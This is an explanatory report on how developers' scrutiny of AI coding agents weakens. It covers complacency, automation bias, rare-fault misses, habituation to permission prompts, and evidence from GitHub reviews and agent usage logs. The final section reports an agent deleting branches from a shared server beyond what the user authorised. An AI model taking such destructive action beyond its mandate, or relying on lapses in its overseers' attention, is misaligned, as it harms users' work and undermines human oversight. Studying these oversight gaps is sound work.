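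Complacency, or checking too little, is one way of relying too much on an automated system. Another is automation bias, in which a person gives the system's advice too much weight and uses it instead of looking for evidence themselves. Automation bias can lead to an omission error, in which the person does nothing because the system raised no alarm, or a commission error, in which they follow wrong advice.

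Suppose an agent reports that it has finished a refund feature and that all the tests pass. A complacent developer merges the change without opening the file. A developer with automation bias may open the file, see a line that ignores refunds, and assume the agent had a good reason. Complacency mainly affects whether developers look at the code, while automation bias mainly affects whether they judge it correctly. The two can be hard to tell apart because both developers merge the same bug.

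### Monitoring a machine that is usually right

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that tested how well 40 people noticed the failures of an automated monitoring system in a flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe the first experiment, which had 24 participants, in more detail.

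Each participant had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. A computer handled the third task, watching four meters for pointers that had shifted from their normal position. When the computer detected a shift, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers warned participants that the automation was not completely reliable, but told them to focus on the other two tasks.

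Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The groups differed in how many the computer caught.

| Group | Faults the computer caught per block | Faults left for the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

In the first block, the participants with constant automation did not differ significantly from those with variable automation. In all 11 later blocks, the constant group noticed significantly fewer of the faults that the computer had missed. The variable group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. The constant group then improved but still did worse than the variable group.

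The two constant subgroups did not differ significantly from each other, even though one had a much worse computer. The subgroups were small, so a modest difference could have gone undetected, but the result suggests that people stop watching a system because it behaves consistently, even if it isn't especially good. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed opinion of a device when they first encounter it, and that each similar encounter reinforces it. A developer could therefore check an agent less if it fails at a steady rate, even a fairly high one.

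Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the meters was their only task, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. They became complacent only when other work competed for their attention. Many developers likewise do something else while the agent runs.

Both groups had reason to pay less attention to the meters, because the researchers had told them to concentrate on the other tasks and an unnoticed fault corrected itself after ten seconds without doing any damage. Yet the variable group noticed far more faults than the constant group and did no worse at tracking or fuel management. The constant group could apparently have watched the meters more closely with little effect on their other tasks. The simulation was also easier in one respect than auditing code, because anyone who looks at a shifted pointer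 can see it, while a developer can look at code with a silent defect and miss it.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and argued that both depend on attention. People with several tasks shift their attention from the automated one to those they have to do themselves. Because the automation is usually right, nothing bad happens, which encourages them to give it even less attention the next time. People can also look at the evidence of a failure without noticing it, so a log showing that a developer opened a file does not prove that they examined it.

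The review found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias affected both individuals and teams, and training and instructions did not prevent it. Professional experience therefore does not guarantee protection against either problem, although most of this research concerns aviation and similar monitoring work, where the operator's task differs from reading code.

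### Why people miss rare faults

An auditor can also miss a larger share of faults simply because faults are rare. Psychologists have studied this mostly with visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and report whether it is there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

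The effect can be much larger. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

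*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether rarity changes people's sensitivity to targets or their threshold for reporting them. When targets were rare, the threshold (c) was 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but sensitivity (d′) did not change significantly. People could still tell a target from a harmless object but needed more evidence before they reported one. The size of the increase in threshold is uncertain, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

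Some rise in the threshold is reasonable when faults become rarer, and the basic signal detection model shows how much. If an auditor wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a missed fault and a needless objection as equally bad, the best threshold is

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

where p is the share of changes that are faulty. The table shows the result for an auditor with a d′ of 2.

| Share of changes that are faulty | Best c | Share of faults caught | Missed faults per 100 changes | Needless objections per 100 changes |
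|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 46% | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.05 |

When one change in a hundred is faulty, this auditor makes the fewest mistakes by missing 90% of the faults. But if missing a fault is k times as bad as objecting needlessly, the best threshold c is ln((1 − p) / (p × k)) / d′. When k is 99, c returns to 0 even at a fault rate of 1%, and the auditor should catch 84% of the faults.

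Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people probably learn from it how rare the targets are. A developer who approves a change and then sees every test pass gets similar feedback, though the tests may have missed the same fault. Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect in some classification tasks, where people start to count milder cases as examples of what they are looking for. Caruso and colleagues note that researchers have not seen this reversal reliably in visual search.

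Boredom may explain part of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether the participant had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between rare and common targets.

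These two explanations are not fully consistent. Someone who answers "nothing there" while their mind wanders should lose sensitivity as well as appear to have a higher threshold, as should a developer who approves changes unread, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable loss of sensitivity. Mind wandering may matter most in long, monotonous tasks like the one Dewis and colleagues used. A developer approving a long series of routine changes could be in a similar state, but nobody has shown that the rarity effect is equally strong in code review, where code takes longer to read than a display of letters and a developer can also look for faults by running the program.

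### When checking less makes sense

A developer who checks less is not complacent if the check would cost more than it saves. Checking pays when

p × q × L > C

where p is the chance that the change contains a fault, q the chance that the check finds it, L the loss if the fault escapes, and C the cost of the check. Suppose that a check finds 60% of faults, an escaped fault costs $5,000, and a check costs $60, or 36 minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour.

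| p | Expected loss prevented (p × q × L) | Gain or loss from checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $300 | +$240 |
| 0.03 | $90 | +$30 |
| 0.02 | $60 | $0 |
| 0.01 | $30 | −$30 |

The developer should check every change if the agent makes a fault in one change out of ten, but doing so wastes money if the agent improves to one in a hundred. The break-even fault rate is C / (q × L), which is 0.02 here.

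Developers cannot see p. Suppose it is 0.03, so that checking pays. A developer who finds 60% of the faults, or 1.8 per hundred changes, may mistake that for the fault rate. At 0.018, a check seems to prevent a loss of only $54, so the developer stops checking. They then find no faults, which seems to confirm the decision until an escaped fault does visible damage.

A run of good work is also weaker evidence than it may seem. After 50 sound changes in a row, a fault rate of 5.8% would still be compatible with the record at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 2% would take 149 sound changes in a row, even if the developer could recognise every fault. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people overestimate what language models know, which would lower their estimates of p further. It also cites a finding that people rely on an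 AI more when checking its output takes more effort, which is what the cost rule recommends if the other numbers are right.

Rare but very large losses cause a different problem. Suppose that most faults cost $5,000, but one in 500 exposes customer data and costs $10 million. The average loss is then about $25,000, and a check prevents an expected loss of $150 even when p is only 0.01. A developer who had seen the consequences of 100 faults would still have an 82% chance of never having seen an expensive one. Judging from those faults, they would estimate L at $5,000 and conclude that checking costs more than it saves. The rule also treats a small chance of a $10 million loss as equivalent to its average cost, which is wrong for a company that such a loss would bankrupt.

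One way to deal with this is to apply the rule to each change. A correction to a help page and a change to the login system may be equally likely to contain a fault, but L differs enormously between them. Wu and colleagues' respondents who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands without checking them, which is consistent with this approach. Wu and colleagues also cite usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may be saving effort on routine actions and stepping in when something seems risky, although the data don't show whether they step in at the right moments.

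The developer who does the checking may bear only part of the loss from a missed fault. If their share of the $5,000 is $500, in lost time or embarrassment, checking is worthwhile for them only when p exceeds 0.20. At fault rates between 0.02 and 0.20, the employer would want a check that the developer has no personal reason to make. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon which found that keeping supervisors vigilant requires higher pay as the AI becomes more accurate.

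*Flow-by-Flow* also points out that greater accuracy need not reduce total harm. In its example, AI triples the number of applications an agency has to review while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Similarly, if a team's agents made three times as many changes with half as many faults in each, and its developers caught the same share of faults, the number of faults reaching users would rise by half, even though each change would deserve less checking than before.

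*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a rule of this kind on an AI reviewer that checked financial summaries written by another AI. The instructions counted each line lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours lost, which made checking every line worthwhile when the error rate was above 4.5%. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it made about 1.5 more lookups for each doubling of the rate, but it did not follow the predicted pattern exactly. Developers rarely know the true rate, and the experiment does not show how they would behave if they did.

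### Silent defects in a programming experiment

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people check a coding agent that sometimes fails without visible signs. They began by interviewing 12 regular AI users, who described something like an informal rule for when checking was worth the effort. They checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or the AI had been doing well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one of them said. Some had deliberately chosen to check less, while others realised they were doing so only after something went wrong.

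For the main experiment, the researchers recruited people who knew at least basic Python and analysed results from 36 of them. Each participant used an agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect, and one that failed visibly. Participants had to get the code through automatic checks before handing it over. The silent defects passed these checks, but the researchers had told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples, or question the agent.

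One participant did not work on their last silent defect, which left 71 cases. Participants resolved 28 of them, or 39%. Success depended heavily on the task.

| What the function should do | Silent defect | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes held back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped members who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 |
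| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Put members in a waiting list | Kept the first request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 |
| Combine duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

Few participants simply trusted the automatic checks. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something more, but in 23 of those cases what they did was too general to help, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" the code. In another 40 cases they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants understood the evidence in 30 cases and corrected the defect in 26. In the remaining two of the 65 cases, they resolved the defect without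 a task-specific test.

Most of the misses therefore happened before the participant had any evidence to judge. To find the bug in the function that added up charges, a developer had to think of testing a charge followed by an equal refund, which would have given the wrong total. A test with a cancelled charge would not have revealed it. Complacency, in the sense of not looking, explains little of this, though participants might have thought of better tests if they had been more suspicious. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort.

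Participants seldom knew they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Its new display of an agent's requirements and assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make their final decisions meaningfully more accurate.

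Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. They averaged 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones, and the difference also appeared among the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed, with a larger share of the time spent not typing when they resolved the defect. The extra time includes fixing the defect as well as checking. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

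Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, which matters if long use of agents weakens that skill. Experience with agents was not significantly related to success, but 36 people are too few to rule out that months with an agent make developers better at auditing it. If agent experience had been as strongly correlated with success as Python skill was (0.34), a study of this size would have had only about an even chance of detecting it.

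After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were more often relevant and they more often understood the results. Practice could also explain the improvement.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may therefore be enough to restore trust, although the second group had only six people and Dissanayake and colleagues describe the result as suggestive. Within a round, participants resolved silent defects at almost the same rate before the visible failure (38.9%) and after it (40%).

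The published counts also disagree slightly. A 40% success rate after a visible failure means 14 successes among 35 defects, but the two groups' successes add up to 13. If the missing success belonged to the smaller group, that group would have 2 successes out of 11, and the difference between the groups would no longer be significant in a simple test on the counts.

The experiment gives a catch rate, but the results don't include how often participants objected to correct code, so they can't be used to calculate sensitivity or threshold. Of every three tasks, one contained a silent defect and another failed visibly, so faults were far more common than they would be with a good agent. If the rarity effect applies to code, developers could do worse in ordinary work. They could also do better, because they would know the project and care more about the result.

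The participants were 19 to 35 years old, averaging 25, and most rated their Python as intermediate. They wrote single functions in one short session with an agent they had not used before, so they didn't have months to learn its weaknesses, get used to its prompts or merge their style with the agent's. Evidence about those changes has to come from studies that follow people over time, such as *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which followed reviewers of agents' pull requests.

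## How scrutiny changes over months of work with agents

In laboratory experiments, people who monitor reliable automation start checking it less within minutes. Whether developers check their agents less over months is harder to establish, because no experiment has observed them for that long. Researchers have instead used records of ordinary work, such as who approved a change, how many comments they wrote and how often they stopped the agent. These records rarely show which changes were faulty, so they are better evidence of how much developers check than of how many faults they catch.

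### Approvals and comments in open-source projects

*Habituation at the Gate* follows 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public GitHub projects. They submitted 11,429 reviews in 2025, over up to 207 days, though half the people submitted 17 or fewer. The researchers divided each person's reviews into ten groups (deciles) from earliest to latest, then pooled each decile across people.

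| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

From reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. The rise in approval was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between those halves, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

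These figures count reviews, and a pull request can receive several. A reviewer who comments twice and then approves has an approval rate of 33%. If the same reviewer later comments once and then approves, the rate is 50%, even though every pull request is approved in both periods. Part of the rise could therefore mean that reviewers had fewer rounds of discussion, which may or may not have caused them to miss faults.

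The researchers rely most on the link between approvals and comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those whose rate barely changed wrote about as many as before. But some of this link is automatic, because a review that approves a change probably contains fewer comments than one that doesn't. If approving reviews averaged 0.3 inline comments throughout and all others averaged 1.28, the rise in approvals alone would cut the overall average from 1.01 to 0.86, about two-thirds of the observed decline, even if nobody became less thorough in either kind of review.

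### Trust, workload or habituation

*Habituation at the Gate* offers three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' work deserved more trust. They may have approved changes to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have become habituated, approving by reflex after many good experiences. The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload.

They argue that trust alone is not the explanation, because a reviewer who trusted an agent more would approve more of its changes but still inspect them as deeply. That does not follow, because checking less can be a sensible response to rarer faults. Better code also leaves less to comment on, so one would expect fewer comments whether reviewers had justified trust in the agent or had become habituated to it.

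The evidence on workload is ambiguous too. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of that was probably waiting time, since few reviewers spend 13 hours reading one change. The longer wait suggests that agents' pull requests were piling up or had become a low priority. If backlogs pushed reviewers towards approval, those whose delays grew most should have become the most approving, but the correlation between delay and approval was only 0.08 and could be due to chance. Delay is a poor measure of workload, however, so the weak correlation doesn't rule out backlogs as an explanation.

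A fourth possibility is that the agents improved while the reviewers stayed the same. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025. Requests for changes halved, which is what would have happened if the share of faulty pull requests had halved and reviewers had kept objecting to the same proportion of them. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they could not test this directly, but they made several indirect checks.

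The first check was a comparison with human-written changes in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved human-written changes 37.8% of the time and agent-written changes 30.7% of the time. By June, the rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agent-written changes was about 10 points higher. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient towards everyone. But the same pattern would appear if agents had improved and people had not, or if agents had taken over the easier changes and left people with the difficult ones. The comparison also covers the whole pool of reviewers instead of following individuals, because only 26 people had reviewed enough agent-written changes in both the earlier and the later months. The July approval rate for human-written changes, 22.2%, is unreliable because it is based on only 207 reviews.

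The typical size of agents' pull requests did not shrink, so having less to read does not explain why reviewers approved more. But size is a poor measure of quality. A 60-line change from an updated agent may contain fewer faults than one the same size from its predecessor.

The researchers also estimated, for each reviewer separately, whether approval depended more on the date or on how many reviews that person had done. It appeared to depend on the number of reviews and not on the date. But any one person's review count rises over time, so the two effects are hard to separate with 17 reviews.

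Among people who reviewed several agents, approval of Copilot, Codex and Devin rose by similar amounts, 9 to 10 points each. The researchers take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, since one agent's improvement would not raise approval of the others. But several agents could have improved at once. In the full sample, only Copilot's approval rate rose by more than chance could easily explain. It rose by 9.1 points, compared with 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, while Cursor's fell by 1.4.

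The data therefore show that many reviewers came to approve agents' work more readily and write less about it, but not that more faults escaped. Establishing that would require seeded faults or records of later defects.

### What the comments said

In a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) analysed the same 11,429 reviews by the same 400 people and again found that approval rose, from 30.5% to 36.6% when every reviewer counts equally. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the first study. The follow-up confirms the first study's calculation, but anything unusual about those reviewers, projects or months would affect both results. An independent replication would need other reviewers or a later period.

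The new part of the study is its analysis of 10,104 inline comments. If reviewers had stopped thinking about the code, their comments might have become vaguer or more formulaic. Yu and colleagues measured the variety of vocabulary, the unpredictability of the words, the share of references to specific code, and whether the comment asked for something, for example with a verb such as "rename" or a question mark. None of the four measures declined significantly. Between the earliest and latest tenths of comments, the share that asked for something went from 73.3% to 70.7%, and the average length went from 17.6 words to 17.5.

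Reviewers thus wrote fewer comments, but of much the same kind. The similarity is some evidence against a general loss of care, but it covers only the changes that reviewers commented on, and someone who approves a change without reading it leaves no comment to analyse. The median comment was also only 11 words long, which makes gradual changes in wording hard to detect.

Yu and colleagues had more success with sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would predict, but the direction of the change varied between reviewers. A reviewer's comments would also change in this way if they moved from reviewing the user interface to reviewing the database, even if they checked just as much.

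They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to tell whether five consecutive comments came from the earlier or later half of a reviewer's record. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of its "late" answers that were right) and recall (the share of late groups it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Because 55% of the groups were late, always answering "late" gives a precision of 0.55, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.71. The classifier had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.74, but it recognised only about 38% of the early groups. A simpler classifier that used the four measures of wording scored 0.485, well below the 0.71 from always answering "late".

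Even the margin of 0.03 may overstate what the better classifier learned. Two of its three inputs measured how closely a group of comments resembled the reviewer's first five. The groups overlapped, so the earliest ones included some of those five comments and were bound to resemble them. Up to a third of the early groups could be affected. Nobody had established which reviewers were habituated, so "late" means only that a comment came later, and a company that used this classifier to warn of careless reviewing would mostly be detecting how much time had passed.

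### A company that set out to double its output

The role of workload is clearer in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer per month. The researchers obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

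The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

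Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of where people's attention went.

| Human review received | Per 100 pull requests at the start | Out of the 310 that replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | about 150 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have spread a fixed amount of careful attention over more work. A developer can stay as interested, skilled and suspicious as before and still examine a much smaller share of what the agents produce.

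Company policy also caused part of the decline. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. No person had to look at those changes, so individual reviewers' habits can't explain the missing human reviews.

He et al.'s comparison of AI-written and other changes differs from the one in *Habituation at the Gate*. They compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. After the mandate, pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written were no less likely than others to receive a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. Reviewers at this company apparently did not examine AI-written code less carefully than other code. The labelled changes might still have been harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

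Although people reviewed much less, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The results don't rule out a gradual one, because someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change, and silent defects can take a long time to notice. The AI reviewers may also have caught faults that people no longer looked for, in which case human scrutiny could have fallen a great deal without visibly affecting the software.

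### Developers' own accounts

Developers' accounts of their work do not suggest that checking declines uniformly. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, 95 professional engineers answered the same questions in October 2024 and April 2025. They rated whether they spent less or more time on six activities when using AI, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant about the same.

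The researchers averaged the ratings for reviewing, testing and debugging and subtracted the average for designing, writing and refactoring (reorganising existing code). The difference rose from 0.26 to 0.53, a statistically significant shift towards verification. Ratings for creating software fell and ratings for checking it rose, but neither change was significant alone. The average rating for reviewing code rose from 2.93 to 3.16, which could be chance. Of the respondents, 40% raised their rating for reviewing and 23% lowered it.

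Their written answers were also mixed. One engineer recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking" six months earlier. Another said that questions about whether code was correct, maintainable and secure were taking up more time. The share of engineers who named maintainability as their main concern about AI tools rose from 3% to 19%, so at least some had grown warier with use.

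These are respondents' impressions, and spending more time checking doesn't necessarily mean catching more faults. Most respondents used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and fewer developers then used agents that could carry out a whole task. Still, the survey is evidence against the idea that long use of AI makes everyone less careful. In both the survey and the GitHub data, a substantial minority changed in the opposite direction from the majority.

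### Automatic approval and interruptions

Developers can also supervise an agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of Claude Code sessions to report how this changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

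Anthropic suggests that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt the agent. Experienced users let it run and step in when they see trouble. On this reading, their more frequent interruptions are a sign of active monitoring, and users who no longer read every prompt may have more attention for the few actions that matter.

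The less favourable reading is that users have given up one check without adding an equally good one. They still interrupt only 9% of turns, and The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised how little that rate had risen. An interruption also does not necessarily mean that the user has caught a fault. Claude classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, in 14% because they had enough help to continue or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% because they had changed the requirements.

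Anthropic also acknowledges other explanations for the rise. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code's default settings at the time required manual approval, so beginners may have been following the defaults rather than being cautious. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from other users. The data covered only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions within about five months was using the agent several times a day.

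The change in approval mode could account for some of the extra interruptions, but probably not all. Suppose each mode had its own fixed interruption rate and experience affected only the choice of mode. Users would then have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatic mode and only 1% in manual mode for the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic approval went from 20% to 40% of turns. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so users or their tasks probably changed in other ways too.

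The number of interruptions alone isn't enough to confirm either reading. A researcher would also need to know which actions were harmful and how often users stopped them in time. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This decline doesn't fit the explanation that experienced people intervene more because they monitor better, but a more capable agent would also need fewer interventions.

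### Which actions developers let through

Even among the respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey who said they checked most or all of the agent's code with care, 61% often let some type of action through without close review. Such approvals vary in risk, since looking up documentation on the internet is usually harmless, while reading a file of passwords may not be. Respondents made some distinction between types of action. The share who often approved without close review was highest for access to the internet, external services or connected tools, at 36%, and lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%.

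Respondents who often approved one type of action without close review tended to do the same with others. If these habits had been unrelated across the seven types, and each had been as uncommon as the rarest, about 81% of respondents would have had at least one, but only 64% did. Carelessness or confidence about actions therefore seems to depend partly on the developer or their project.

Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which mattered because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more freely. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical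 or operational harm, approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than others did.

In 48 of 77 combinations of development activity and action type, developers who gave their agents more autonomy approved requests without close review more often. Greater autonomy was not associated with greater use of any safeguard. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether they had become less careful over their months with agents or had worked this way from the start.

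Developers' reasons for intervening suggest that they watch more for mistakes about the task than for dangerous actions. Sixty-five per cent stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This may be because risky commands are rare, but developers focused on getting a working feature may also pay little attention to what the agent does along the way.

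### Why repeated prompts lose attention

Permission prompts fit the definition of habituation better than pull requests do, because a prompt appears many times a day in the same place and with much the same layout, while each pull request contains different code. The developer needs to read the command, which is the only part of the prompt that changes.

Attention to computer security warnings can fade quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, studied this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes their main result: activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning. Anderson and colleagues also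 found that people habituated substantially less to warnings that changed their appearance, both in the scanner and in tests that tracked mouse movements.

A later experiment by members of the same group shows that the response keeps weakening. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned 22 people while they viewed 20 warnings and 20 ordinary software screens. Each image appeared six times, for three seconds each time, in random order. Another 20 screens appeared only once, to distinguish habituation from general tiredness. In most of the brain regions where repetition had an effect, activity fell steadily with each showing.

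The decline in brain response was broadly similar for warnings and ordinary screens, although some regions responded more strongly to the warnings overall. Activity rose in two regions of a network that other researchers have linked to inattention and mind wandering.

A weaker brain response does not by itself mean a worse decision, since the brain may need less effort to recognise a familiar image. The participants only had to say whether each image was common in their experience. They did not have to approve anything, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. The experiment also showed exact repeats, while an agent's requests differ in their wording.

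Medical Xpress (2018) describes a study by Anthony Vance, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues that combined a five-day laboratory experiment with three weeks of privacy permission warnings in everyday use. In the laboratory, attention fell over the working week but recovered at least partly between days. Over several months, a developer may therefore become habituated to an agent's prompts and partly recover many times. Someone who approves 100 prompts in an afternoon could be less attentive at the end of that afternoon than at the start of the next morning.

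In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the refusal rate for dangerous commands fell within a single session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers who clicked through prompts fastest may also have been the most likely to reach 50, which would exaggerate the decline. Even so, 5% is low, given that ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. If the testers refused harmless prompts at a similar rate, they were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones late in the session.

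Users seem to examine plans more critically than single commands. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans probably contain more to disagree with, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people read them more carefully. But people may do so, because plans come up less often, describe the work in ordinary language, and cover choices that developers have opinions on.

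By June 2026, 62% of users had at some time bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. A developer can make that choice once and then have no further permission decisions to become habituated to.

If coding styles merge so that every change has the same layout, naming and comments, successive pull requests will look more alike. Reviewers might then respond less to each new one, which would make code review more like answering repeated prompts. No experiment has tested this with code, and the content of each change would still differ.

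### What a request to clean up branches authorised

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several incidents from the company's internal log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a project, and it can exist on a developer's computer, on the team's shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

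The user had approved getting rid of old branches. They had not said that the agent could delete anything from the shared server, and may have meant only the copies on their own machine. They also had not chosen the pattern that decided which branches counted as old. In its account, Anthropic attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted instruction and an overeager model. It doesn't say whether a permission prompt appeared before the command ran, so it is not clear whether a person had a last chance to stop the deletion. It also doesn't say whose work the branches contained or whether anyone recovered them.

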